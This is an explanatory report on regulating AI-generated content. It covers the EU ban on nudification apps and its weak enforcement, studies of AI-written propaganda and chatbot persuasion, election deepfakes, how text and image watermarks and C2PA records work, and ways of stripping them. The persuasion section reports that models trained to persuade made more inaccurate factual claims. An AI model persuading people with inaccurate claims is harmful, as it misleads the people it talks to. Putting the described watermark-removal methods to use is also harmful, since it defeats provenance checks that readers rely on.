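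The American law helps only after someone has published the picture, and each victim has to find it and ask for its removal. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* quotes Henna Virkkunen, a Commission vice-president, as saying that removal after the harm is not nearly enough. But a removal order works whatever tool made the picture, while the EU ban can be enforced only by finding the tool's owner.

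### The ban's first day

On the morning the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in Germany and Italy. Mantzarlis and a colleague tested ten sites with a realistic picture of a person who did not exist. None rejected the picture for its content. The sites' main precaution was to have users tick a box saying they had consent.

This test doesn't prove that the sites broke the law, because the ban protects only real, identifiable people. A site could claim that it would have refused a photograph of a real woman, though it is hard to see how its software would detect the difference. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators either inspect how the sites process uploads or set up a legal way to test them with photographs that volunteers have donated.

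The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for larger companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A site with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000, which its owner might treat as a cost of doing business. The law also binds developers outside the EU who offer their systems there (Osborne Clarke, 2026, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*), but a fine may be hard to collect from an anonymous owner abroad. The Austrian Green party complained in a press release that Austria had not named an enforcing authority by December 2, and called for the sites to be taken offline at once (Grüne, 2026).

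Pressure on the companies that provide services to the sites or help people find them may work faster. The sites Mantzarlis examined relied on services from Cloudflare and Google, and Meta carried advertisements for the platform behind one of them. On the first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps out of their stores, search results and social networks. But at least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, and pressure on app stores cannot withdraw those models.

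### Does generated propaganda persuade?

OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 partly because it feared automated political propaganda. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) tested how well GPT-3 could write it. They took articles from real covert campaigns, which journalists or researchers had traced to Russia or Iran, and had GPT-3 write new articles making the same claims. Among 8,221 Americans, 24.4% agreed with a claim without reading anything, 47.4% after reading the original propaganda and 43.5% after reading GPT-3's version. GPT-3's articles thus had 83% of the original's effect (19.1 points out of 23.0), so using them would have saved a propagandist money but not made the propaganda more persuasive.

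Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write political messages for 8,587 people and found that messages using the reader's personal details were no more persuasive than general ones. Many people had expected such tailored messages to be the main danger.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. A conversation changed opinions 41% to 52% more than a written message from the same model. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and the changes that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

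Lin and colleagues (2025) also tested chatbot persuasion during the 2024 American presidential campaign. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect earlier research had found for political advertisements. But the participants were paid to talk to a chatbot about politics, while a campaign would first have to get undecided voters to do so in their free time.

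### The elections of 2024 and 2026

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation, including AI-generated misinformation, as the most serious global risk for the next two years. That month, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission later fined the consultant behind the call $6 million.

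Researchers then found fewer such fakes than many had expected. The Alan Turing Institute counted 16 that spread widely during the British general election and 11 in the European and French elections together. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election-related misinformation its fact-checkers rated. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined cases from elections around the world. Half were not meant to deceive, including a candidate's speech translated into another language in his own voice. Most of the others could have been made cheaply without AI, for instance by giving an old video a false caption.

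These counts cover only fakes that someone noticed, so they would miss a false recording that spread through private messages. They also exclude ordinary text, which looks the same whoever wrote it. They are good evidence that obvious fakes did not flood the 2024 elections, but much weaker evidence about persuasion.

By the 2026 midterm elections, American campaigns were openly using AI. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026), citing the journalism institute Poynter, reports that this spending was over 3,000 times the 2024 level. That implies campaigns spent only about $60,000 on such ads in 2024, so almost any serious use would have produced a huge multiple. Groups on the Republican side paid for about 90% of the ads.

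Some political videos used AI-generated scenes instead of stock footage. Others invented speech, including a fake monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. By October 11, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% carried no disclosure. Many didn't need one, because there is no general federal rule and the state laws mostly cover deceptive pictures or recordings of candidates, not generated scenery such as a wheat field.

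### A watermark in the choice of words

Labelling laws depend on a technical way to mark generated content, and text is the hardest to mark because it has no pixels in which to hide a signal. The best-known method, from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), hides the mark in the choice of words. Before each token, a program randomly splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, using the previous token as the seed, so the split keeps changing. The program then adds a fixed number, δ, to the model's score for every green token, which multiplies that token's odds relative to any red token by e^δ.

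If δ is 2, a green token's odds against a red one rise by a factor of about 7.4. If "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely and only "grey" is green, the probability of "grey" rises from 50% to 88%. If the model gives a red token a probability of 99.9%, as it might for the last word of a famous title, that probability falls only to 99.3%.

Anyone who can reproduce the lists can check a text without running the model. Let T be the number of tokens, G the number that are green, and γ the green share of the vocabulary. The detector computes

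z = (G − γT) / √(T · γ · (1 − γ))

which measures how far the green count exceeds what chance would produce. The same formula appears in recent work such as *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026). With γ = 0.5, a text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. If it contains 130, z is 30 / 7.07, or 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a threshold of 4, which unmarked text should exceed about three times in 100,000.

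The mark is much harder to detect in a short text. If 26 of 40 tokens are green, the same share as before, z is only 1.9. Editing also weakens the mark. If someone replaces half of the 200 tokens with their own words, about half of the new words will be green by chance, so the total falls to around 115 and z to 2.1. The real effect is a little worse, because each new word also changes the lists for the word after it. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes a variant that avoids this by keeping the lists fixed.

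The z-score is also imprecise and flags slightly more unmarked text than the theory predicts, according to *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025). Watermarks still provide a much sounder basis for identifying generated text than the detectors of 2023 had, because detection depends on a pattern the developer added, and plain vocabulary doesn't count against the writer.

### Claude's watermark

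Anthropic announced in August 2026 that its new Claude models would mark their text worldwide. *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company uses a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which does not favour any list of words. In a simplified version, the program draws two candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities. A secret key and the preceding words give each candidate a score of 0 or 1, and the program picks the one with the higher score. If the two candidates differ, the winner has a score of 1 three quarters of the time instead of half. A detector with the key can add up these scores over a long passage. If both draws are the same word, that word carries no mark. Averaged over all possible keys, each word is exactly as likely as it would be without the watermark.

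Critics objected that any influence on word choice must make the writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice on marking, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters had therefore set a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Anthropic cites a Google test in which users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally. The objection does apply to the green-list method, which changes the odds of each word being chosen.

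A better objection is that a mark doesn't show whether Claude came up with the content. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that a press release written by a person might carry an AI mark merely because Claude had tidied it. Anthropic answers that proofreading changes too few words to leave a detectable mark. But a translation carries the full mark, since Claude chooses every word. If a charity in Nairobi writes its annual report in Swahili and has Claude translate it, the detector can't distinguish the English version from a report that Claude invented. Anthropic accepts that the mark shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point. The absence of a mark shows even less, because the text could come from another company's model.

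### Marks in pictures and records attached to them

A picture has far more room for a hidden mark. In a common design, the developer trains two networks together. One hides a message in tiny changes to the pixels, and the other learns to read it after the picture has been cropped, compressed or recoloured. The mark therefore survives a screenshot, but it may not survive a deliberate attack. Zhao and colleagues (2023) showed in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* that passing a picture through another generator can erase such marks with little visible damage. Attackers can also try to copy a mark onto a genuine photograph to make it look fake.

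C2PA, an open standard shared by camera makers and software companies, attaches a record to a file of where it came from and which programs have edited it, without changing the pixels. The program that writes the record also computes a fingerprint of the file and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has changed the picture without updating the record.

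This makes the record hard to forge, but it is easily lost. A screenshot doesn't copy it, and many websites delete it when users upload a file. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a marked AI video to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it was not real. A valid signature also doesn't prove that the scene shown is real. In 2025 Nikon had to revoke its cameras' certificates after a photographer got a camera to sign a picture it had not taken.

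Developers increasingly use both methods because they fail in different ways. A watermark can still identify a picture that has lost its record, and a record can hold details of edits that would not fit in a watermark.

### Three sets of labelling rules

Kovalchuk (2026) explains in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* that Article 50 of the EU's AI Act gives different duties to developers and to the people who use their systems. Developers must put a machine-readable mark in everything their systems generate. Organisations must disclose when they publish deepfakes. They must also disclose when they publish generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The American law firm Barnes & Thornburg advises that ordinary marketing does not automatically count as a matter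 of public interest, but that a public report on health or consumer safety might.

China acted earlier than California and requires more. Its rules require a visible label on generated content that could mislead people, as well as a hidden record in the file. Platforms must check files for this record and label posts as generated, possibly generated or suspected of being generated. California's law covers only developers with more than a million monthly users and does not apply to text.

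| | EU AI Act, Article 50 | China's labelling measures | California's AI Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | August 2, 2026 | September 1, 2025 | August 2, 2026 |
| Later dates | December 2, 2026, for marks from older systems | None | 2027 for platforms, 2028 for new cameras |
| Covers text | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hidden mark | Developer | Developer | Large developers |
| Visible label | Publisher of deepfakes and some texts | Developer and platform | Developer must offer it as an option |
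| Free detection tool | Not in the Article itself | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Set by other laws | $5,000 per violation per day |

The EU's extra four months applied only to the rule that developers must mark their systems' output, and only to systems already on the market before August 2. The Slovenian regulator AKOS says the duties to disclose deepfakes and chatbots were not delayed. The marking rule exempts tools that help with standard editing or do not substantially change the user's input. About 190 companies and organisations had signed the EU's code of practice by August, according to Anthropic.

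A hidden mark helps readers only if a program looks for it and displays the result. China already requires platforms to do this, and California will from 2027. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act does not, which is a serious weakness because few people will download a suspicious picture and run it through a detector.

### Satire and lawful speech

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls published a parody of a campaign advertisement that used an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice to call her incompetent. California then banned deceptive election fakes and allowed parody only with a prominent label. Kohls sued. Judge John Mendez observed that a label of the required size would have filled the screen. He blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025 as a violation of free speech.

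The EU's labelling rule is less strict. For an obviously satirical or artistic work, the publisher only has to disclose the use of AI in a way that doesn't spoil the work, so a line in the credits may be enough.

The European Union's nudification ban has no exception for satire as such. It does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts, or any picture that does not show an identifiable person. A cartoonist can therefore still draw a prime minister naked, but a realistic fake of the same scene would be illegal even if its purpose were political. Lawmakers considered this justified because the ban is narrow and protects people's dignity. The loss to satire seems small, since satirists have plenty of other ways to ridicule a politician.

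The Electronic Frontier Foundation and other critics of the Take It Down Act argue that platforms will delete lawful pictures whenever someone complains, because they have only 48 hours to decide and face a penalty only for leaving a picture up. The law contains no penalty for false complaints. Its supporters reply that a victim can't wait weeks while a picture spreads through her school. Both points are sound, and a penalty for knowingly false complaints would answer much of the critics' objection without slowing removals.

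### Open models and missing labels

Labelling rules work best on the companies that least need them, because someone who wants to deceive people can choose an open model and leave the label out. The published code for the first Stable Diffusion added an invisible watermark to every picture, but users could turn it off by changing a line. Later methods build the watermark into the model itself, though further training can weaken it.

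The laws also apply to developers of open models. The AI Act exempts much free and open-source software from its other rules, but not from the nudification ban or Article 50. Under the ban, whether a developer's correction after misuse is adequate depends partly on how the developer released the system, for instance as open source. The Commission's draft guidelines, open for comment until January 8, 2027, are meant to explain how the ban applies in practice. From January 2027, California will also bar websites that host models for download from knowingly offering generators that leave out the required marks. This could make unmarked generators harder for casual users to find, but existing copies will keep working.

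Defenders of labels also point out that most people use hosted services and have no reason to remove a mark. If nearly all innocent generated pictures carry one, newspapers and platforms can sort them quickly and spend their time on the rest. The risk is that people may take a missing label as a sign that a picture is real. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that putting warnings on some false headlines made readers trust the rest more, including false ones that nobody had checked. Labels can also make people doubt accurate material. Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that people believed headlines less when they were labelled "AI-generated", even if the headlines were true or a person had written them.
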